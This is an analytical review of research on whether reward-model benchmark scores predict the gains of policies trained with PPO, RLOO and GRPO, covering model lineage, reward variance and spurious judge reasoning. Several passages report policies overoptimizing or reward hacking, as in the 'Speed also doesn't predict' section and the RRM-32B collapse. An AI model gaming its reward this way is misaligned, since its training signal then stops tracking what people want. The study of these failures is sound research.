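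The best policy's lead in the average comes mostly from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 5 points more than the policy trained with the smaller UltraFeedback model. When Ivison and colleagues took the PPO prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70-billion-parameter reward models produced large gains, and the best policy rose from 46% before training to 62%. The smallest reward model did worse on any prompts other than the UltraFeedback prompts it was trained on. A better reward model may therefore matter more for a narrow goal with suitable prompts than for an average over many skills.

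*Nemotron-Cascade*, the recipe for reasoning models, reports a similar pattern in a newer setup. Training a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition by about 3% but changed code results by less than 1%. The smaller reward model also pushed the policy toward longer answers.

It is unclear why the Tulu results level off. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that standard PPO stagnates because the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. Its method repeatedly corrects the reward model for the current policy's answers, without collecting new labels, and training then reaches a higher reward. This could be part of the explanation, but Tulu 3 8B DPO reached the same level as the PPO policies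 without using a reward model, which suggests that the preference data or the starting policy sets the limit. In that case, no reward model trained on those data could do much better, and once a reward model is good enough, a higher benchmark score would not predict a better policy. The Tulu evidence also comes from one group, since RewardBench 2 and the earlier study share four authors.

### High scores from another lineage

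The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16. The policies trained on them with PPO averaged 55.6, which is 1.5 points above the starting policy, while the first nine reward models in the table produced an average gain of 6.0 points.

Two comparisons isolate the effect of the starting model. With both datasets, the same learning rate and one epoch of training, the reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 67.9 on RewardBench 2, and its policy reached 60.4. The two built on Llama Instruct scored higher, at 72.9 and 71.9, but their policies reached 54.5 and 55.8. With the Tulu data alone, policies trained with the two Tulu-based reward models averaged 59.5 and 60.3, and those trained with the Llama-based one averaged 56.4. These gaps between policies are several times larger than the differences between seeds. A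 developer who used the benchmark to choose a starting model for a new reward model would have picked Llama Instruct, which led to worse policies.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The lineages they compared are closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in the later training that the Allen Institute and Meta gave them. The PPO experiment left out reward models from unrelated families because PPO is harder to implement when the reward model and the policy divide text into tokens differently. One of the excluded models, built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, had scored 73.3, slightly above the best Llama-based model. The reward model doesn't need to be built on the same model as the policy, though. Reward models built on Tulu 3 8B RL, which is two training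 stages further along than the policy, worked fine.

The effect of training data is smaller and less certain. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. A Tulu-based reward model trained on both datasets did as well as any, so the lower scores come from leaving out Tulu data rather than from using Skywork data. Malik and colleagues attribute them to the prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu data, which these two reward models were not trained on. That agrees with what Ivison and colleagues found for their smallest reward model. But the datasets also differ in size, how the labels were made and who wrote the answers. The Tulu data include answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, so a reward model trained on them has already been trained to score the policy's own answers.

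Only three of the five mismatched reward models, the Llama-based ones, are good at best-of-16, though the paper describes all five that way. The two Skywork-only models scored 50.0 and 49.2, lower than all of the first nine reward models except the one that scored 48.0. A developer who ran best-of-16 with this policy would have had some warning about the Skywork-only models but would have been reassured about the Llama-based ones.

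### What might cause the lineage effect

The best-of-16 experiment used the same policy that PPO started from, so the Llama-based reward models were better than the others at picking good answers from the policy before training. The problem in PPO must involve either the answers that the policy wrote later or some property of the scores other than which answer ranks first.

One possible explanation is the scale of the reward models' scores. Halving the spread of a model's scores has the same effect under PPO as doubling the KL penalty, unless the training code rescales the scores first. A policy kept that close to its starting point would improve only a little, as these did. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the penalty coefficient lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This makes a poorly chosen penalty a less likely explanation, but a 35% reduction would only offset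 a spread about a third narrower. The KL divergence of each trained policy from the starting policy would show whether the penalty had held it back.

Reward models may also inherit preferences from the models they start from. In an appendix, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own family higher than the others did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models trained on the same data. It can't affect best-of-16, where all the answers come from Tulu, but under PPO a Llama-based reward model could pull the policy toward Llama's style. This doesn't explain why the pull should hurt the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a capable assistant, and writing more like it shouldn't erase a policy's gains in mathematics or coding.

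*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian et al., 2026) reports a related effect in ten leading open reward models. The models' scores reflected different human values depending on the base model, and the difference persisted when the source and amount of preference data changed. Inherited biases could therefore plausibly cause problems when the reward model and policy come from unrelated families. They explain little here, because Tulu and Llama Instruct had the same pretraining.

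Another possible explanation is PPO's value model, an additional network trained to estimate the baseline. Many implementations start the value model as a copy of the reward model. If RewardBench 2's implementation did, changing the reward model also changed the baseline, so we can't attribute the result to the reward model's scores alone.

All 17 runs used the same policy, which is the largest gap in the evidence. We can't tell whether Llama-based reward models are bad for Tulu policies in particular or whether these three are bad for PPO with any policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would test this. If lineage is what matters, the Llama-based ones should do better with that policy.

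### Later evidence on lineage

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* comes closest to running that test, though none of the later studies covered here runs it directly. It used 13 reward models, including a Llama-based one from the RewardBench 2 project, to train four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with RLOO, a policy gradient algorithm that needs no value model. It also rescaled the rewards in every batch, which removes differences in scale. RewardBench 2 accuracy still correlated negatively with the policies' gains, so neither score scale nor the value model can be the only reason that benchmark scores predict gains poorly. But the study was designed to compare measures of accuracy and doesn't separate its results by family.

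Choosing a reward model from the same family as the policy is not enough to make accuracy a good guide. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used only Qwen3 reward models and policies, and trained the policies with online DPO. The reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate, but in seven of eight matched comparisons they trained a policy with a lower peak rating. A reward model from a different family also doesn't always harm the policy. InternLM2-7B-Reward trained the third-best of the nine Llama policies in the Arena experiment. Matching the lineage seems a sensible precaution, but the direct evidence for it comes from only three reward models and one policy.

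### Other benchmarks make the same mistake

In another appendix, Malik and colleagues ran the 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. RewardBench 2 scores correlated with the others at between 0.89 and 0.97. The correlations with the policies' averages after PPO, calculated from the published scores, are as follows:

| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three trained on flipped labels |
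|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 |

All five benchmarks give the Llama-based reward models high scores. The original RewardBench does worst, ranking the five mismatched reward models above all the others. The votes in PPE are the least misleading, but mainly because they hardly distinguish the 14 serious reward models, which score between 59.5% and 63.5%. The benchmarks score a reward model without reference to any policy, so it gets the same score whether it matches the policy well or badly. Better prompts or harder questions wouldn't change that.

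### Copy the recipe, not the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues still recommend using RewardBench 2 to choose a ready-made reward model for best-of-n. For PPO, they call a good score necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave companies the same advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, adding that a reward model needs to mirror the model it will train.

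The table contains one direct test of this advice. The top-scoring reward model used both datasets, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch. Training a reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same data and settings lowered the benchmark score by 5 points but raised the policy's average from 54.5 to 60.4. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model for one epoch takes only 64 GPU hours, a twelfth of what a PPO run takes. The main obstacle is that the developer needs the preference data, which some reward models' makers don't release.

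The results give much less reason to prefer a high-scoring recipe. The reward model that scored 49.8 was trained for three epochs at a learning rate nearly seven times as high, and its policy reached 60.2. When the reward model's starting model and data matched the policy's, every recipe that scored about 50 or more worked equally well, as far as nine runs can show.

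## Why accuracy can miss what policy gradient training needs

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but policy gradient algorithms also use the distances between them. Two studies from Princeton use this difference to explain why accuracy predicts training results so poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026), by Shuning Shang and four of the same six researchers, argued that some ranking errors do no harm and a few even speed up training. The theory in both papers is convincing for simplified policies, but the measures derived from it have so far improved only modestly on accuracy.

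### Reward variance

Reward variance is the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to one prompt. Write r̄ for the average score of those answers. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

The second form shows that it is half the average squared gap between two answers from the policy.

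Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often. Listed from worst to best, reward model A scores them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, and reward model B scores them 0.2, 0, 0.8 and 1. A ranks every pair correctly. B swaps the bottom two, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%. But the variance of B's scores is 0.17, while the variance of A's is 0.0005.

In the simplest model of a policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Policy gradient training then changes the logit of answer y at the rate

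$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\left(r(x,y) - \bar r\right)$$

For the best answer, this product is 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075 with A and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 with B, so the policy learns about 17 times as fast with B. In best-of-n, the two reward models would do equally well whenever the sample includes the best answer.

An answer therefore has little influence on training if its score is close to the average, or if the policy hardly ever writes it. When variance is low, one of these is true of every answer, and the gradient almost vanishes. That alone doesn't prove that training stays slow, because a small gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives vanish too, which rules this out. They conclude that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

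$$\left(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The result holds for ordinary language models that write one token at a time, and it limits the increase in both the true reward and the reward model's own score.

Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. In a second theorem, a perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while another that ranks nearly every pair wrong improves it quickly because it scores one good answer far above everything else. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly, and Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accurate reward models are bad for training. They expect inaccurate ones to do more damage in the long run, so the theorem is about the early part of training, where developers usually stop.

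### Can't a developer just multiply the scores?

Multiplying all of A's scores by 17 would remove its disadvantage in the example, so raw variance depends partly on the scale of the scores. To correct for this, Razin and colleagues had each reward model score 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts, and divided its scores by their overall standard deviation. After that step, reward variance is roughly the share of a reward model's total variation that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which give the policy no information about which answer to prefer.

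They also tried scaling up the rewards, but it didn't change their results. In practice, an algorithm estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. When the true gradient is tiny, the estimate is mostly noise, and scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise along with the signal.

Some algorithms rescale the rewards for each prompt separately. GRPO normally divides them by their standard deviation, so a prompt whose answers all score almost the same counts as much as any other. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes how this can harm image generators, whose usual reward models give very similar scores to all images for one prompt. Dividing by such a small spread makes the generator optimize for trivial differences, and its score keeps rising while the images get worse. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance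 Increase* (2025) takes a gentler approach, spreading the rewards out while preserving their average and order, and reports significantly faster GRPO training.

### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM, a public reward model, supplied the gold reward. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback's existing answers. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which keeps the ranking of answers to each prompt the same but lowers the reward variance.

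| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half of the prompts | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |

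Training on the flattened ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. Later the order changed, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. Accurate reward models also moved the policy less far from its starting point for the same gain in gold reward.

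After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and a negative correlation with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But these figures come from six reward models, and the setup can't really separate the two explanations. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five trained proxies identically. Only the flattened ArmoRM breaks this match, and it is an odd case because it gives almost no signal on half of the prompts. Training with it is bound to be slower, much as if those prompts had been deleted.

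The appendix has four more versions of the experiment, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, and the link to gold reward is much weaker in each.

| Version | Variance and proxy reward | Variance and gold reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers and gold reward | Variance plus accuracy and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
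| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance reliably predicts how fast the policy raises the score it trains on, which is the theorem's main subject. Whether the answers also improve depends on whether that score is right. The paper points out that in the version with the weakest results, the five trained proxies had almost equal variance, so variance could do little to distinguish them.

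Speed also doesn't predict how training will end. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well in best-of-n, but under PPO two of them quickly made the policy worse through reward hacking.

### The best reward model depends on the policy

A reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. For example, it may give one excellent answer a high score and all other answers the same low score. A policy that sometimes writes the excellent answer gets a strong training signal, while a policy that never writes it gets none, because all its answers score the same. Razin and colleagues use this to prove that there are pairs of reward models where each trains some starting policies quickly and others arbitrarily slowly, even if all the policies are equally good to begin with. No single ranking of reward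 models could therefore be right for every starting policy.

They tested this with four public reward models and six policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward model, and ran each combination three times.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
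| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes from policy to policy, but the RewardBench leader was best for four of the six. Its lead with the last policy is within the noise. Always picking the RewardBench leader would have lost about 5% of the best available gain on average, compared with 12% for a random choice. Picking the reward model with the highest variance would have lost 22%, because RM-Gemma-2B always had the highest variance and was the least accurate on the policies' own answers. Averaging variance with accuracy, as in the Pythia experiment, would have lost about 6%. So on these public reward models,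 choosing by the theory's measures works no better than choosing by RewardBench score, though four reward models are too few to settle it.

The results also depend on the policy gradient algorithm. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO, the reward model that led on RewardBench became the worst of the four for Pythia-1B, with a gain of 0.067 compared with 0.131 for the best.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

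*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses the same update rule to analyze what happens when a reward model scores an answer incorrectly. The effect depends on whether the error shifts probability toward a bad answer.

The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. A less obvious one is giving a middling score to a bad answer that the policy writes often. The policy won't settle on that answer permanently, but it can get stuck on it for a long time.

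Many errors are benign. If an answer scores below the policy's average, its logit falls, and it rarely matters whether the score should have been −0.3 or −0.9, unless the answer was actually the best one. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes are also benign, at least for a while. The paper guarantees this only for answers whose probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of time in the simplest setting. A long enough run can still reach a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates.

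Finally, an error can be beneficial. The paper's example has five possible answers. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. The policy starts with a 50% chance of writing the mediocre answer and, in the hardest version, a 5% chance of writing the best. Compare training on the true rewards with training on a faulty reward model that scores the mediocre answer at −1:

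| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Logit change with true reward | Faulty reward | Logit change with faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each of the three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the average score at the start is 0, so the best and mediocre answers are both above average. But the policy writes the mediocre answer ten times as often, and the mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast. The probability of the best answer falls at first. Soon the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average score approaches 0.8, and the best answer is rare and only 0.2 better than average. When the best answer's probability is 2%, its logit rises at a rate of about 0.004, less than a tenth of the initial rate.

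With the faulty rewards, the average reward is −0.9 and only the best answer is above it, so that answer's probability rises from the start. The faulty reward model gets three of the seven meaningful pairs wrong because it fails to rank the mediocre answer above any of the three bad ones, but it still trains the better policy sooner.

This example also shows that reward variance at the start of training doesn't by itself predict how quickly the policy improves. The true rewards, which train the policy more slowly, start with a variance of 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the faulty ones. Their variance collapses later, as the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

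The paper proves that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. If p is the best answer's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with true rewards and at most as fast as p^(−1) with the faulty rewards. Because these exponents are close, making the best answer a million times rarer increases the guaranteed ratio between the two times by a factor of only about three, though the actual delay could be longer.

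The theorem assumes that learning one answer has no direct effect on the others, and its conclusion can reverse when answers are similar. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, as a correct but clumsy proof resembles an elegant one, rewarding it can lead the policy toward the best answer, and scoring it low would do harm. If making one of the two more likely makes the other less likely, the policy may never reach the best answer.

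The theory in both papers also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while a real algorithm estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The results on errors cover a single prompt and a policy far simpler than a neural network. The same is true of most of the earlier paper, apart from the variance bound.

There is some direct evidence that real language models stall in this way. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two formatting constraints in each answer, such as beginning with a verb. When one constraint was much easier and each earned half a point, the policy could learn the easy one and ignore the other. When it earned points only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

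### Harm-aware accuracy

Benchmarks usually have no true scores, only a preferred answer and some rejected ones, so nobody can sort the errors exactly. But one kind of probably harmless error is easy to recognize. If every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, none of them should attract probability, even if the preferred answer scores lower still. Harm-aware accuracy forgives these errors. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer, y₁⁻, …, y_K⁻ for the rejected ones, and r̄ for the policy's average score. An item counts as correct when

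$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\{\, r(x, y^+),\ \bar r \,\}$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2 and a single rejected answer scores 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as an error if the policy's answers average 0.4, but not if they average 1.0. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies for different policies, as a good measure should allow according to the theory. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* estimates the average from ten sampled answers per prompt, which adds little computation.

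The paper's validation used 13 public reward models, most of which had RewardBench 2 scores, ranging from 30.6 to 84.1. Each was used to train four small policies with RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, three times per combination, for a total of 156 runs. ArmoRM, again the gold model, measured the policies' gains and relabelled the test pairs, so the reward models and the policies were judged by the same standard. Accuracy was measured on 500 of the training prompts, and separately on RewardBench 2 without its ties domain.

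The values here are calculated from the paper's appendix, which lists the numbers behind its plots. Regret is given as a percentage of the largest gain.

| Policy | Spearman: accuracy | Spearman: harm-aware | Spearman: RewardBench 2 | Regret: accuracy | Regret: harm-aware | Regret: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 18% | 0% | 24% |
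| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies, and about as well for the others. The two measures are almost identical for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This policy had no assistant training, and its answers presumably score so low that the rejected answers in the test pairs are nearly always above its average, so harm-aware accuracy excuses almost no errors. A further variant that gives more weight to answers the policy is likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions.

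The two cases of zero regret depended on small differences in harm-aware accuracy. In both, GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored highest on this measure, while OffsetBias scored highest on ordinary accuracy. GRM's lead over OffsetBias in harm-aware accuracy was only two of the 500 prompts for the larger Llama and four for the smaller one.

Neither measure predicted the worst outcome. InternLM2's 1.8-billion-parameter reward model ranked sixth of 13 in accuracy on the training prompts, but it made two of the policies much worse. After training with it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won under 1% of comparisons with its original version, as judged by a GPT model. Yet the same reward model produced the largest gain of all for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. This is the clearest example in either paper of a reward model whose value depends on the policy. RewardBench 2 did rank it second from last, which matches the results for the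 two policies it harmed but not for OLMo.

The correlations were much higher when the paper used a different gold model, although it describes the results as similar and harm-aware accuracy still did better than ordinary accuracy. With a Skywork reward model as gold and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy, the correlations were 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy, compared with −0.11 and 0.40 with ArmoRM as gold. Five of the 13 reward models in that version came from the same Skywork series as the gold model, and these five agreed closely with it and trained the five best policies. Without them, the correlations are 0.51 and 0.67, still far higher than with ArmoRM. The paper's statement that the correlations stay below 0.4 therefore applies to its main experiment, and how well accuracy predicts policy quality seems to depend heavily on the choice of gold model.

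Disagreement over labels can't explain the weak results for RewardBench 2, because ArmoRM supplied the labels there too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* attributes the results to prompts that differ from those used in training. That explanation fits Wen and colleagues' finding that accuracy lost predictive power under PPO when they reworded their test prompts. A developer who can afford to label a few hundred pairs on the actual training prompts would probably learn more from those pairs than from the public leaderboard.

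### How the design differs from RewardBench 2's own experiment

The Princeton results look worse for the benchmark than Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, and much of the difference probably comes from study design.

One reason is that the Princeton set had no counterpart to the three flipped-label reward models, which produced the positive correlation in the runs that included them. The lowest-scoring reward model at Princeton, RM-Gemma-2B, got 30.6 on RewardBench 2, but it gave the second-largest gain for two of the four policies and the third-largest for another. The set had no reward model that was bad for every policy, which would have been easy for the benchmark to rank correctly.

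The two groups also measured success at different points. Malik and colleagues reported each policy's best checkpoint, which gives a reward model that trains policies slowly a chance to catch up. The Princeton group used the same settings for every run and stopped after two passes through the prompts, so policies that improved slowly scored lower. Theories about training speed should therefore matter more in the Princeton design. They may matter less to a company that can keep training until the policy stops improving.

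The outcomes also differed. Averages over nine tasks can level off because the policy has reached the limit of its ability in mathematics or code, while ArmoRM's score can keep rising with changes in style that those tasks don't measure.

Low reward variance may be one reason the Llama-based reward models did so badly with a Tulu policy. Malik and colleagues cite the finding about variance, and say that results like it are why the ties domain of RewardBench 2 measures the margins between scores. But they don't report how widely those reward models spread their scores over Tulu's answers. Checking this would take little extra work, since they had already scored 16 answers to every prompt for best-of-n.

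A mismatch with the policy does not seem to be the only problem. The Llama-based reward model from the RewardBench 2 project gave some of the smallest gains for the two Llama policies tested at Princeton, ranking among the bottom four for both. However, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, built on the same Llama 3.2 series as those policies, gave the largest gain for both. It was also the best for Qwen, so its success with the Llama policies may have little to do with their shared lineage.

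## Two judges with equal benchmark scores and opposite training results

Generative reward models, or judges, can explain their verdicts in writing, so researchers can check their reasons. In February 2026, Lai and colleagues checked the reasons given by two judges that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. The policy trained with one judge improved, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. Lai and colleagues blame the collapse on the second judge often picking the right answer for the wrong reason, and they propose a score that measures this. The score predicted their training results far better than accuracy did, but most of its advantage comes from a single judge.

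### The matched pair

The first judge, Qwen3-14B, is a general-purpose open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. The second, RRM-32B, has 32 billion parameters and was trained specifically to judge. Each judge reads a prompt with two answers and names the better one. RewardBench 2 items have four answers, so Lai and colleagues split each item into three pairs, which raises the score for guessing from 25% to 50%. The other two benchmarks are the human votes in PPE and HelpSteer3, which contains experts' preferences with their written comments.

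| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B (%) | Accuracy, RRM-32B (%) | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B (%) | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

The last two columns give the share of each judge's correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons.

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO on prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judges compare pairs of answers, so another model, STEP3-VL-10B, wrote one fixed answer to each prompt for comparison. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the fixed one, and −1 otherwise. It also got −1 if its answer was too long, which kept it from winning through length alone. The limit was 60% longer than the fixed answer for short answers and 40% longer for long ones.

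Reward rose steadily in both runs, so the slow training that Razin and colleagues describe can't explain the difference. Lai and colleagues regularly tested both policies during training on science and mathematics, code, instruction following and general requests. The average score kept improving for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B but fell sharply for the one trained with RRM-32B. The two judges' benchmark accuracies, which differ by at most 0.6 points, did not predict this overoptimization.

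### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The paper illustrates its explanation with the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer expresses sympathy and gives a short list of ways to recover. The other describes the brain's response to anxiety and tells the user to practise more. A judge correctly prefers the first answer, but only because its bullet points make it easy to scan. According to the reference explanation, the first answer is better because of its empathy.

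The two explanations receive the same score on a benchmark. But during training, the policy can learn to write bullet points without the empathy, and a judge that actually decides by format will keep rewarding those responses.

Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and they define two measures:

$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{right verdict, wrong reasons}}{\text{all right verdicts}}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{right verdict, right reasons}}{\text{all items}}$$

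Fidelity therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, it is 0.741 × 0.600 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.410 = 30.6% for RRM-32B.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro decides whether the judge's reasons are right by picking out the deciding factors from a reference explanation and checking whether the judge's explanation includes them. An explanation fails if its reasons differ from the reference's or are vague, such as "A is more detailed than B".

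The policy receives only the +1 or −1, not the explanation, so bad reasons do no harm by themselves. They matter only if a judge that gives them also tends to reach wrong verdicts on the new answers that the policy writes during training. Measuring both judges' accuracy on answers from late in training would test this, as would checking whether the collapsed policy had filled its answers with bullet points. The paper reports neither, although its introduction states that high rates of spurious correctness "directly drive" the decline.

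### Seven judges behind the correlations

Lai and colleagues also trained four judges, two from Qwen3-8B and two from Qwen3-14B. At each size, one judge earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other earned it only if its explanation also matched the reference, a method they call R-Align. They then used these judges, and the untrained Qwen3-8B, to train the same policy as before.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Wrong reasons (%) | Fidelity (%) | Policy average |
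|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | – | – | 53.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | about 54.8 (inferred) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

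The Pearson correlation between accuracy and the policies' averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. For fidelity, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.96, with 0.947 on HelpSteer3.

The paper doesn't state how many judges these correlations cover, or the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B. Assuming seven judges and an average of 54.8 for that policy reproduces five of the six published correlations. The sixth, for fidelity on RewardBench 2, comes out at 0.89 instead of 0.92. That average is slightly higher than the untrained policy's, so if it is right, either the collapse only undid the earlier gains, or the correlations use a checkpoint from before the worst of the collapse.

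Seven judges are few for any correlation, and here one of them has an outsized effect. The published scores also give the correlations without RRM-32B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as published | Fidelity, as published | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

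Fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but accuracy is no longer a poor one. A developer could also have used accuracy to choose well among these seven judges. The larger R-Align judge, which trained the best policy, was the most accurate on HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2 and tied for first on PPE.

Fidelity did not reliably predict small differences between policies either. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity on all three benchmarks, yet the average score of the policy trained with it rose from 59.1 to 59.4. The same training raised Qwen3-8B's fidelity on two of the three benchmarks, but its policy's average score fell from 58.1 to 57.6. These changes are small enough to be chance.

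### What else differed between the two judges

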